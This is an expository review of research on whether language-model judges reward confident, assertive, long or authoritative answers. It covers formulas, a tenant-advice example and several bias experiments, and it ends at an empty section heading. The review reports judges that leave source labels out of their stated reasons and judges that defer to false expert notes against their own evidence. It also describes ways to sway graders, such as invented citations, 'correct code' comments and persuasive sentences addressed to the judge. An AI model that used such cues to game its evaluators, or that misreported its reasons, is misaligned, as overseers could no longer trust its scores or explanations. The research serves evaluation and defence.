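# How language-model judges predict outcomes for confident, fluent or authoritative advice

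## Language-model judges and the advice they assess

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores an answer, or picks the better of two, in place of a human rater. The answer usually comes from another language model. Developers use judges because open-ended answers are hard to grade by rule. An ordinary program cannot tell whether a letter of condolence is kind or a piece of financial advice is sensible. People can, but they are slow and expensive. Lambert's (2025) textbook on training chat assistants, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more, and the cost of one from a strong model at less than a cent.

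Assertive wording, length, a neat layout or the name of an institution can make an answer look better without changing what it recommends. Researchers have spent several years testing whether language-model judges score answers higher for these features. Some judges are now also used to estimate what will happen to a person who follows a piece of advice. The question is whether they predict a better outcome when the advice sounds more confident, fluent or authoritative but recommends exactly the same action.

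### Scoring one answer, comparing two

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item being evaluated and, optionally, a reference such as a model solution. The function returns a result (a number, label or ranking) and sometimes an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of language-model judging, described the trade-off between them. Pairwise comparison scales poorly, since 20 answers make 190 pairs. Pointwise scoring avoids that problem, but it may miss a small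 difference between two answers, and its scores are likely to change with a different judge model. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) ties the choice to the purpose, with comparison for collecting preferences and scoring for when the absolute level matters, such as marking a student's work.

Scores and comparisons can also disagree. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not pick the higher-scoring answer when it compares the two side by side. A coarse scale can also hide the effect of wording, since two versions of an answer might both score 7 out of 10 even though one wins four in five comparisons between them. But the order of the answers can change the result of a comparison, so Zheng and colleagues suggest a cautious approach, which is to run the judge twice with the order swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

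The judge's instructions also matter. MT-bench, a set of 80 test questions by Zheng and colleagues, comes with a prompt for the judge, which Lambert reprints. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but it also includes an instruction not to let the length of the answers influence the evaluation. These instructions are in tension because adding detail makes an answer longer.

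### Where the scores go

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) distinguish judges that evaluate, judges that help to train a model and judges that label data. In evaluation, the most familiar use, a developer runs an assistant on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and a judge grades the answers. In data work, a judge labels a large body of text or helps to choose the examples a future model will learn from. Some systems also run a judge while responding to a user. The assistant drafts several answers, and the user sees only the one the judge ranks highest.

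In training, the judge's score becomes a reward, the quantity that another model learns to raise. Developers often break the score into a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where x is the question, y the answer, s the score on criterion c_k, and w_k the weight of that criterion.

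*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes using a judge to train a model that predicts what a computer environment will display after a software agent acts. The judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the mean is multiplied by five to give a reward between 5 and 25. For part of the data, a program also checks the prediction and returns either 0 or 25. The developers mix judge and program at nine to one, using the program to guard against reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well, but a program can seldom check advice to a person in this way.

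### How ratings become behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training on ratings, has three steps in Lambert's account. Developers first teach a model to respond to instructions. They then show raters pairs of answers, record which one each rater prefers, and use the record to train a reward model. A reward model learns from preference comparisons to give the score that another model will learn to raise. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

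$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of one means a chance of about 73%. In the last step, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant moves from its starting point.

Training from AI feedback replaces human raters with a language-model judge. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model compares two answers and selects the one that better fits a written principle. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have a lot of noise and little bias, while AI ratings have little noise and a lot of bias. Noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but bias does not. If a judge adds half a point for an assertive tone, the training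 algorithm cannot distinguish it from half a point for better advice, so the assistant gradually becomes more assertive. These ratings are usually foresight feedback, which raters give before anyone knows the consequences of the advice. Raters give hindsight feedback after seeing real or simulated consequences.

### One question and four answers

Suppose a tenant writes to a chat assistant: "My landlord wants to raise my rent by 10% when my lease renews in two months. I would like to stay. What should I do?" Here are four invented replies.

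| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | Offer your landlord an 18-month lease in return for a 5% increase, and send the offer in writing this week. An empty month costs a landlord a twelfth of the year's rent. |
| Hedged | You could perhaps offer your landlord an 18-month lease in return for a 5% increase, and possibly send the offer in writing this week. An empty month may cost a landlord a twelfth of the year's rent. |
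| Assertive | You should definitely offer your landlord an 18-month lease in return for a 5% increase, and you must send the offer in writing this week. Without question, an empty month costs a landlord a twelfth of the year's rent. |
| Assertive with a citation | You should definitely offer your landlord an 18-month lease in return for a 5% increase, and you must send the offer in writing this week. Without question, an empty month costs a landlord a twelfth of the year's rent, as a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Tenancy Economics* established. |

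All four replies recommend the same offer, on the same terms and by the same date, and give the same reason for it, so their substance is identical. They differ in surface cues, which are features such as assertive wording, length, layout or a citation that can change while the substance stays the same. "Perhaps", "possibly" and "may" are hedges, words that express uncertainty. The mention of a journal is an authority cue, a surface cue that appeals to a real or invented expert, institution or publication. The journal here is invented. None of the replies promises that the landlord will agree, because a promise would add a claim and change the substance.

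Published lists of judge biases make much the same distinction. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) puts length, authority and assertiveness under "superficial quality", which covers traits of language that are associated with apparent competence but need not reflect real performance. The order of two answers falls under a different heading because it is a property of the comparison, not of either answer. *BiasScope* (2026) includes bare phrases such as "studies show" in its definition of authority bias, so an authority cue need not name anyone.

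Hedges blur the boundary slightly. Read strictly, "may cost a twelfth" is a weaker claim than "costs a twelfth", and weaker than the arithmetic supports, so a strict grader could reasonably mark the hedged reply down.

### Correct, helpful, and what happens next

A judge can assess each of these replies in several ways. One is to check whether the reply is correct, which requires little beyond the reply and some general knowledge, such as that one month is a twelfth of the year and that a longer lease is a sensible offer to a landlord who dislikes empty flats.

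A judge scoring advice for helpfulness can reasonably give some weight to presentation. A tenant in a hurry may get more use out of a plain reply than one with a qualification in every clause, so a somewhat higher score for the plain reply would not obviously be a mistake.

An outcome prediction is a judge's estimate of what will happen after a user receives or follows advice. For advice to a tenant, for example, the judge might estimate the probability that the new lease will raise the rent by less than 10%. The outcome will be known in two months.

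The text of the reply is not enough to settle whether the advice will work. If the present monthly rent is one unit, a landlord who accepts the offer collects 12 × 1.05 = 12.6 units over the next year. A landlord who refuses, loses the tenant and finds another at the higher rent after one empty month collects 11 × 1.1 = 12.1 units. But if the flat is empty for only a week, refusing brings in about 12.9 units, more than accepting. The break-even vacancy, ignoring fees and repairs, is a little over two weeks. None of the replies includes the local letting time, the tenant's payment record, any legal limit on increases, or whether the landlord believes the tenant would really leave. All four could be correct and helpful, and the tenant could still end up paying the full 10%.

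Advice that works for one person can fail another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) therefore define safety by what advice does to a particular user "when acted upon". They wrote two prompts for the same judge. Both ask it to combine the likelihood and severity of harm, but one concerns a generic user and the other adds a profile of a specific person, based on 14 demographic factors. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), the profile comes instead from what the same person disclosed in earlier conversations. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend more generally that anyone using a language-model judge state the domain, the known risks and the audience for the evaluation.

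Profiles of this kind describe the user but not the landlord or the housing market, so a judge of everyday advice has to fill the gaps with assumptions. The tone of the reply could plausibly affect those assumptions. Ratings have a more definite meaning when the task has a stated objective. In *Under the Influence* (2026), for example, a model rates an advised action before it observes the result, on a scale from −1 (wholly against the task's objective) to 1 (the best possible progress).

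It also matters whether the prediction concerns a tenant who receives the advice or one who follows it. Wording can affect uptake, the probability that a user acts on the advice. For example, a tenant who reads the hedged reply may never write to the landlord, so a judge might have good reason to predict different outcomes for tenants who merely receive the different versions. That reason no longer applies once a tenant has sent the offer, because the landlord sees the same offer whichever reply prompted it.

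### When a difference counts as bias

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), a study of judges that assess computer code, defines robustness as giving the same judgment when a change leaves the meaning intact, and bias as systematically failing to do so. By the same standard, a judge of advice is biased if changing only a surface cue shifts its judgments in a consistent direction over many cases. A single reversal may be chance, since a judge can return different verdicts on identical input.

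Measuring this takes some care. An obvious approach is to collect assertive and hedged answers and compare their average scores, but the assertive ones might also happen to contain fewer mistakes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore define the effect of a trait as a causal quantity,

$$E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

where R is the score, X the question, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of one answer with and without the trait, alike in every other respect. Such twins rarely occur naturally. A language model can write them, though it tends to fix typos and tidy the grammar along the way. The solution in Reber and colleagues is to rewrite the answer and then rewrite the rewrite back again, so that the two versions under comparison have both had the tidying. Even the four replies to the tenant are not perfect twins. The one with the citation is longer than the merely assertive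 one, and a judge that rewarded length would appear to reward authority.

It can be reasonable for a judgment to change with tone, because a person's confidence can be evidence that they are right. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes a "confidence heuristic", in which people who know the right answer sound sure, and sounding sure persuades others. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026) adds that confidence helps when it reflects an accurate belief but can mislead when the facts do not support it.

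An assertive tone is evidence of good advice only if the adviser uses it more often for good advice than for bad. Suppose half of an adviser's recommendations are good, and the adviser uses an assertive tone for 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. An assertive recommendation then has a two-in-three chance of being good. If the adviser uses that tone for 80% of both, the chance stays at one half. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, call the correlation between confidence and accuracy from case to case metacognitive sensitivity. They distinguish it from calibration, which compares average confidence with average accuracy. An adviser who always announces 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the stated confidence doesn't help distinguish the good advice from the bad.

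A genuine citation can add more to a reply than a confident tone, because a reader can look it up. If the source exists and supports the claim, the citation gives a reason to believe the claim and is arguably part of the reply's substance.

This makes it harder to assess a judge that gives the tenant better odds after the assertive reply. The judge has no information that someone wrote the four versions to order, and it may be applying a pattern that holds for human experts but not for these replies. It is doubtful that the pattern holds for assistants, because the training Lambert describes directly shapes their style, and an assertive manner may reflect raters' preferences more than the strength of the model's evidence.

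In the cleanest test, a judge would receive the same facts about the tenant, the landlord and the market, see each reply separately, and estimate the probability that a tenant who sent the offer got a smaller increase. Any consistent difference between its estimates for the versions would be carry-over, the change in an outcome prediction that a surface cue causes when the substance of the advice is fixed. No published study appears to have run such a test, so any answer has to be inferred from experiments on scores and from studies of predictions that did not isolate style.

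## Experiments that add confidence or authority to an answer

In the experiments closest to that test, researchers ask a judge which answer is correct rather than what will happen to a person who follows it. They change the wording of an answer without changing its claim and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Tone cannot make a false answer true, so a judge that switches to a false answer because of its tone has clearly made a mistake.

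### False answers with invented citations

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two tests from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each test has 500 pairs of one true and one false answer. For the authority test, a language model added invented studies, institutions and scholarly phrasing to the false answers. For the confidence test, it rewrote the false answers to sound certain, with phrases such as "it is an indisputable fact". The true answers stayed plain or became casual or hedged. For a question about what happens to a phone that stays on charge past 100%, the true answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the false one cites a 2021 paper for the claim that phones die.

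The judge had to choose which answer in each pair was correct, with no ties allowed, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the correct answer, first with an ordinary prompt and then with two remedies.

| Judge | Cue on the false answer | Ordinary prompt | With a warning | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Invented citation | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
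| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Invented citation | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Invented citation | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Assertive wording | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Assertive wording | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 4 | Assertive wording | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemma 4 did no better than chance when the false answer had invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the three judges, picked the false answer 106 times in 500. Assertive wording had much less effect. Claude made 5 mistakes on that test, and the other two made fewer than 40 each.

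The warning is a paragraph in the judge's prompt that describes the cue, states that citations or certainty do not make an answer more correct, and tells the judge not to mark an answer down for sounding unsure. In self-critique, the judge gives a verdict, reviews it for signs of the bias, and then decides again. The warning worked better than self-critique against citations for all three judges, though only slightly better for gpt-oss-120b. It corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while self-critique corrected 28. When self-critique failed, the judge typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but concluded that it had chosen the answer for its relevance to the question and kept its verdict.

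Self-critique raised Claude's accuracy on the authority test even when the prompt didn't say which bias to look for. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to check for "any systematic bias", its accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.8%. When they defined seven biases without saying which applied, it reached 84.4%, the same as when they named the right one.

### The missing baseline

Yin and colleagues do not report how often the judges picked the true answer before the pairs were edited. Judges get some questions wrong whatever the wording, so without that figure readers cannot tell how many of Claude's 106 mistakes the citations caused.

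The confidence test gives some evidence of whether the judges know the facts, because its questions come from the same collection as those in the authority test. A judge that picks the true answer 99% of the time evidently knows most of the facts, so ignorance is a poor explanation for Claude's 79% on the authority test. It is an even poorer explanation for Gemma's fall from 93% to 51%. The comparison is rough because the two tests may not contain the same questions.

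The rewriting model changed both answers, which makes it harder to tell which edit lowered the judges' accuracy. The paper includes the prompts that strengthened the false answers but not the ones that weakened the true answers. In the authority test, one true answer, on vaccines and autism, ends "not totally sure though". A judge that penalizes hedging could get that pair wrong even if it gave citations no extra weight.

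The printed example from the confidence test has the opposite defect, because its true answer is labelled "hedged" but contains no hedge. It states that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death. The paper does not explain this. The rewriting model probably returned the sentence unchanged, and the manual check might not have caught the omission, since it covered 50 examples of each bias and confirmed that the edits read naturally and kept the facts. If many true answers were left unhedged, the 99% mostly measures how well Claude resists confidently stated falsehoods, and is weaker evidence of how it treats hedged truths.

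The remedies have a related weakness. In the authority test, the invented citation is always on the false answer, so a judge could score 100% by rejecting whichever answer has a citation. The warning may have partly pushed the judges towards that rule. Putting citations on the true answers in half of the pairs would test this.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, used this fuller design to test judges of computer code. They collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect program per problem. They compared the judge's verdicts before and after adding a comment, which cannot affect what the program does. The figures below show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for OpenAI's GPT-4o in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript.

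| Added comment | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| An expert wrote this | −0.1 to +4.1 | −0.8 to −4.3 |
| "Correct code" | +5.3 to +7.8 | −9.4 to −12.3 |
| A beginner wrote this | −4.2 to −6.4 | +4.0 to +7.9 |

The "correct code" comment made the judge more likely to pass any program, good or bad, and the beginner comment made it more likely to fail any program. A test that used only incorrect programs would have shown accuracy falling in the first case and rising in the second, but not that the judge had simply become more lenient or more severe overall. Mentioning an expert had a much smaller effect than just claiming that the code was correct.

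### Hedges and assertive phrases

The confidence test compares assertive wording with plain or hedged wording, so it cannot show whether judges favor assertive answers or mark down hedged ones. An older paper, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), can distinguish the two because it tests three versions of each answer: one unedited, one with an assertive phrase such as "I am confident that", and one with a hedge. In the first of the two parts of its benchmark, EMBER, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and one answer to mark as correct or incorrect. The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4 answers that people had already marked correct.

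| Judge | Unedited | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Assertive phrases did not raise a correct answer's score with any of the five judges, and they lowered it by a few points with some. Hedges lowered the score more, and by a large amount with two judges. If the same pattern held for the tenant's four replies, the plain reply would do best, and the assertive one would have an advantage only over the hedged one.

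Human graders did not treat the hedged answers in EMBER as refusals, though a strict grader might, since some of the hedges are as strong as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the answers to nine people, three for each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% on the unedited answers, 87.3% on the assertive ones and 87.0% on the hedged ones. The sample is small, but a penalty as large as GPT-4o's would have been visible in it.

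The second part of EMBER resembles the 2026 confidence test more closely. For each of 823 instructions, the judge compares a correct answer with an incorrect one. When the correct answer had a hedge and the incorrect one an assertive phrase, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.3%, GPT-4-turbo's from 92.9% to 88.8%, and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0% to 52.2%. The strongest judges of 2024 therefore still chose the correct answer about 90% of the time. The 92% to 99% that Yin and colleagues report for newer judges is consistent with further improvement, although the questions differ and the later test has no baseline.

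The larger effects in EMBER are best read as findings about the particular older models it tested. However, Yin and colleagues tested only comparisons, so their result doesn't guarantee that a newer judge treats a hedged answer fairly when it sees that answer alone. Hedges lowered GPT-4o's performance by 19 points when it marked one answer at a time, but by only 3 when it compared a hedged true answer with an assertive false one. A judge predicting the outcome of a piece of advice would normally see that advice alone.

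Hedges also mattered more when neither answer was clearly wrong. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, where both, one or neither might be correct. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when those answers contained hedges.

Part of that large swing is arithmetic. When one answer was right and the other wrong, hedging the right one cut the same judge's accuracy from 88.5% to 72.0%. In the logistic formula for preferences given earlier, this corresponds to a loss of about 1.1 in the gap between the two scores:

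$$\ln\frac{0.885}{0.115} - \ln\frac{0.72}{0.28} \approx 2.04 - 0.94 = 1.1$$

Subtracting the same 1.1 from the gap that corresponds to 58.6% lowers the preference for GPT-4o to about 32%, most of the way to the observed 22.8%. This calculation is rough because it treats all pairs as equally close, but it shows how a penalty of nearly constant size can have a modest effect when one answer is obviously better and still decide the outcome when the answers are close, as two sensible pieces of advice often will be.

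### A sentence of expert approval

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding a persuasive sentence addressed to the judge changes the score of a wrong solution. GPT-4o wrote solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with deliberate errors in arithmetic, logic or notation. Fourteen judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without a sentence using one of seven persuasion techniques.

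The main results cover four of the judges on six benchmarks, or 24 cases for each technique. Hwang and colleagues average the increase only over the cases in which the score rose. The last column below averages their published changes over all 24 cases, including those in which the score fell.

| Technique | Message to the judge | Cases with a rise | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
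|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You have approved similar reasoning before | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked this | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Reciprocity | I took care over this, so please be fair | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A logical model like you will agree | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Majority | 93% of people agree with this | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
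| Flattery | You are expert enough to follow this | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Pity | I did my best in hard circumstances | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

On this fuller count, appeals to the majority and to pity lowered the average score, and expert approval raised it by about 1.5%. The wrong solutions started at around 3.5 out of 5, so that gain is about 0.05 points.

The effect also varied between judges, which the average does not show. When a solution claimed expert approval, GPT-3.5-turbo raised its scores on all six benchmarks, by 3.3% to 6.2%. GPT-4o lowered its scores on five of the six, and GPT-4o mini on all six, so an authority cue does not always raise a score. Perhaps some judges treat a stray claim of expert review as a reason for doubt, or as irrelevant to the solution. Smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family raised their scores most consistently, and the smallest Llama model raised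 its score by 53% on one benchmark of only 40 problems.

Expert approval also affected comparisons. With no added sentence, Qwen 2.5 14B preferred the first of two sets of solutions in 36% of pairs and the second in 41%, and called the rest ties. With the expert-approval sentence added to the first set, it preferred the first in 41% and the second in 40%. Most of the gain came from ties, as one would expect if a small influence mainly decides close cases. Combining expert approval with an appeal to consistency raised this judge's scores by 5.5% to 9.7%, depending on the benchmark, which was several times the effect of expert approval alone.

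The experiment has no control condition that adds a neutral sentence of similar length, so some of the gains could come from adding any extra sentence.

Hwang and colleagues also tried to protect the judge from persuasion. Telling it to ignore persuasion attempts weakened the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not of appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step before scoring tended to increase the bias, because the judge brought the persuasive sentence into its reasoning. These trials used one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, and one benchmark, so they do not contradict the better results that Yin and colleagues later got from warnings. Yin and colleagues also used newer judges and warnings that were much more specific about the cue.

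### Citations when neither answer is simply wrong

Chen and colleagues found in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) that invented citations could disrupt a judge's accuracy. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues tested such citations as part of a larger framework called CALM. They used 150 pairs of answers from datasets that record which of two replies people preferred. This material is closer to everyday requests than mathematics or trivia questions, which have right answers. A language model attached an invented source to one answer in each pair, and the researchers counted how often the judge's choice changed.

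Ye and colleagues ran the judges at a setting that makes their output partly random, so they also repeated the comparisons without any edit to see how many verdicts would change by chance. ChatGPT changed 34% of its verdicts after the citation and 9% on the unedited repeat. GPT-4o changed 21% and 8%, and Claude 3.5 changed 14% and 9%. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15% and 14%, so almost all of its changes after the citation could have happened by chance.

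The count includes changes in either direction, so it does not by itself show that the judges moved towards the cited answer. The case studies give some evidence that they did, because the judges' stated reasons openly favoured answers with citations, including fake ones. An invented web address changed the judges' verdicts less than an invented book or quotation did.

In plain repeats, the six judges gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time on factual and mathematical questions, but only 86% to 93% of the time on the preference data. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers in the preference data are closer in quality, so a cue can more easily change the verdict, much as the arithmetic for hedges implies.

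### Labels that judges do not mention

A label outside an answer's text can also give the answer authority. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six judges pairs of answers, followed by a line that arbitrarily named the source of each as an expert, a human, a language model or "unknown". After one verdict, the researchers swapped the two labels and asked again. They used 100 pairs of explanations of factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts.

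The judges tended to favour answers with a human label over those with a language-model label, and both over those of unknown origin. On the factual questions, the researchers also tried the expert label, which the judges favoured over the human one. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) cites the same ranking from *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier paper by members of this team.

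Each judge also had to give a short reason for its choice. The reasons almost never mentioned the source labels, typically in 0% of cases and rarely in more than 2%. In the most extreme example, the researchers swapped the date labels "1950" and "2025" on the creative texts. The rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer changed by 71 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the dates.

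Preferring the answer labeled as an expert's can be as reasonable as trusting a confident tone, since nothing told the judge that the labels were false. Leaving the label out of its stated reasons is harder to justify, because a reader who checked them would conclude that the judge had weighed only the content. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges were open about the influence of citations. A judge can praise a citation as good scholarship because it is part of the answer, which is not true of a label.

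If a judge's explanation of its outcome prediction doesn't mention tone or credentials, that would be only weak evidence that they didn't affect the prediction. A researcher would have to vary the tone or credentials and check whether the predicted number changes.

### Judges that can inspect the work

Brown and colleagues tested for these effects in judges that can look up the facts. These judges assess whether a software agent completed a task, and they can read the agent's full record of actions, run code, query databases and open files. In some trials, the researchers added a false note to the judge's instructions, stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently found some requirements unmet. In others, the note stated that all requirements had been met.

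The researchers first recorded each judge's majority verdict over three runs without a note, then ran it three more times with a note supporting the opposite verdict. Programs supplied with the tasks determined the true result. Each judge assessed about 980 tasks, which came from five sources and included database changes, file organisation, web research and software repair. The next table shows the share of correct verdicts that the false note reversed, calculated from the published counts, and each judge's overall accuracy if it received a note only when that note was false.

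| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate with false notes. In most of the reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the expert. Both Claude judges were more likely to defer in runs where they had taken more steps, while the other two judges were less likely to.

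In a case involving a database migration, Sonnet 4.6 judged the work with and without a note. Without the note, it confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived and passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99. With the note, it ran similar checks, found the same 200 records, and failed the work with a stated confidence of 0.70. Because each figure is confidence in the verdict given, 0.70 confidence in failure would correspond to roughly a 0.30 chance of success. Read that way, the note moved the judge from near certainty of success to thinking failure more likely, despite the evidence it had just collected.

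Brown and colleagues then varied the note, using Sonnet 4.6 and a more sensitive measure. They gave the judge a failed piece of work and a list of possible errors, and asked it to mark which ones were present. They then counted how many of the errors it had previously left unmarked it marked when given a note. The judge marked 62% of these errors when the note said they were "definitely" present, and 22% when it said "possibly". It marked 80% when the note was attributed to a domain expert, and 38% when it was attributed to an earlier language-model judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. The mathematics experiment lacked this control, which suggests that authority works here by adding weight to a claim.

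The note stands outside the agent's work and is a claim about the verdict itself, so it is not strictly a surface cue. A confident adviser makes claims inside the advice, where a judge may give them less weight. When Brown and colleagues moved the note from the judge's instructions to a message within the agent's record, its effect dropped from 77% to 43%. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes alleging failure reversed more correct verdicts than notes alleging success. Assertive or authoritative advice would normally push a judge towards predicting success, the direction in which these judges were usually harder to move.

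In their trial of remedies, the researchers added one line warning the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and telling it to reach its own conclusion. This cut the share of correct verdicts that Sonnet 4.6 reversed from 18% to 5%. But some notes had been true and had led the judge to correct its own mistakes, and the warning also cut the share of mistakes it corrected from 30% to 12%. About a third of the corrections across the four judges had involved a useful new check, such as finding an archived copy of a web page that the judge could not open. The warnings in Yin and colleagues' experiment might similarly lead judges to discount genuine citations, but the experiment could not test this because every citation in its pairs was fake.

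### From verdicts to predictions

Several of the cues that misled judges in these experiments bear directly on the question being judged. An invented study supports the claim under assessment, and the "correct code" comment and the expert's note each supply a verdict. Assertive tone alone had little effect on the stronger judges when they compared answers, and the tenant's assertive reply relies on tone alone. The fourth reply adds an invented citation, but the paper it names is about the cost of an empty month, not about whether landlords accept such offers. Even if the citation were real, it would give a judge no reason to raise its estimate of the tenant's chances. None of these experiments tested whether a citation raises a judge's estimate of an outcome that the citation doesn't support.

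Predictions may be more vulnerable than judgements of fact. A judge may know that hair does not grow after death, but it cannot know how long the tenant's flat would stand empty, so it might give more weight to tone. The results on close pairs fit this explanation, as do some of the results on agents. The false expert note reversed 3% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts on software repairs, which tests can check, and 27% on web research. That comparison is confounded, because Sonnet 4.6 had also written the software repairs and may have favoured its own work. A careful judge could instead respond to the missing facts by giving all four replies the same cautious estimate, whatever their tone.

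Even a reliable count of reversed verdicts would not show how much a judge's predictions changed. If a judge raises its estimate of the tenant's chance of a smaller rent increase from 48% to 52%, its yes-or-no verdict reverses after a shift of only 4 points. A rise from 60% to 90% would matter far more to the tenant but leave the verdict unchanged.

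## Experiments that change length and formatting

Unlike an invented citation, extra length and a tidy layout don't necessarily give a judge another claim to weigh. A language model could turn the plain reply to the tenant into three bullet points under a bold heading, or stretch it to 150 words, without changing the offer to the landlord. Researchers have tested both cues since the first studies of language-model judges, and the results for length have changed a good deal over that time.

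### Early tests of length

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers from MT-bench that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 on two. All three judges returned a tie when the two answers were identical, so they could recognise equal answers as long as the wording matched exactly.

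Length soon became a practical problem for public leaderboards. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, a model's score is its win rate against a fixed baseline model, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed this score just by prompting the baseline model to be more or less detailed. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but its win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

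Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \succ b) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here m is the model under evaluation and b the baseline. The θ terms stand for general quality, γ_x for the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ terms for how much that difficulty affects each model. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is its standard deviation, and φ is the weight the judge gives to length. The tanh function levels off, so once one answer is much longer than the other, making it even longer has little effect. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

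After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same three prompts. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and the ranking from human votes on the website Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

A model that gives more detail usually adds some substance, so the swing from 22.9% to 64.3% does not cleanly measure the effect of a surface cue. If part of the preference for longer answers is deserved, the correction removes that part too. The correction also needs both short and long answers from every model to estimate the effect of length, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check whether it has them.

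### Five judges and answers with the same content

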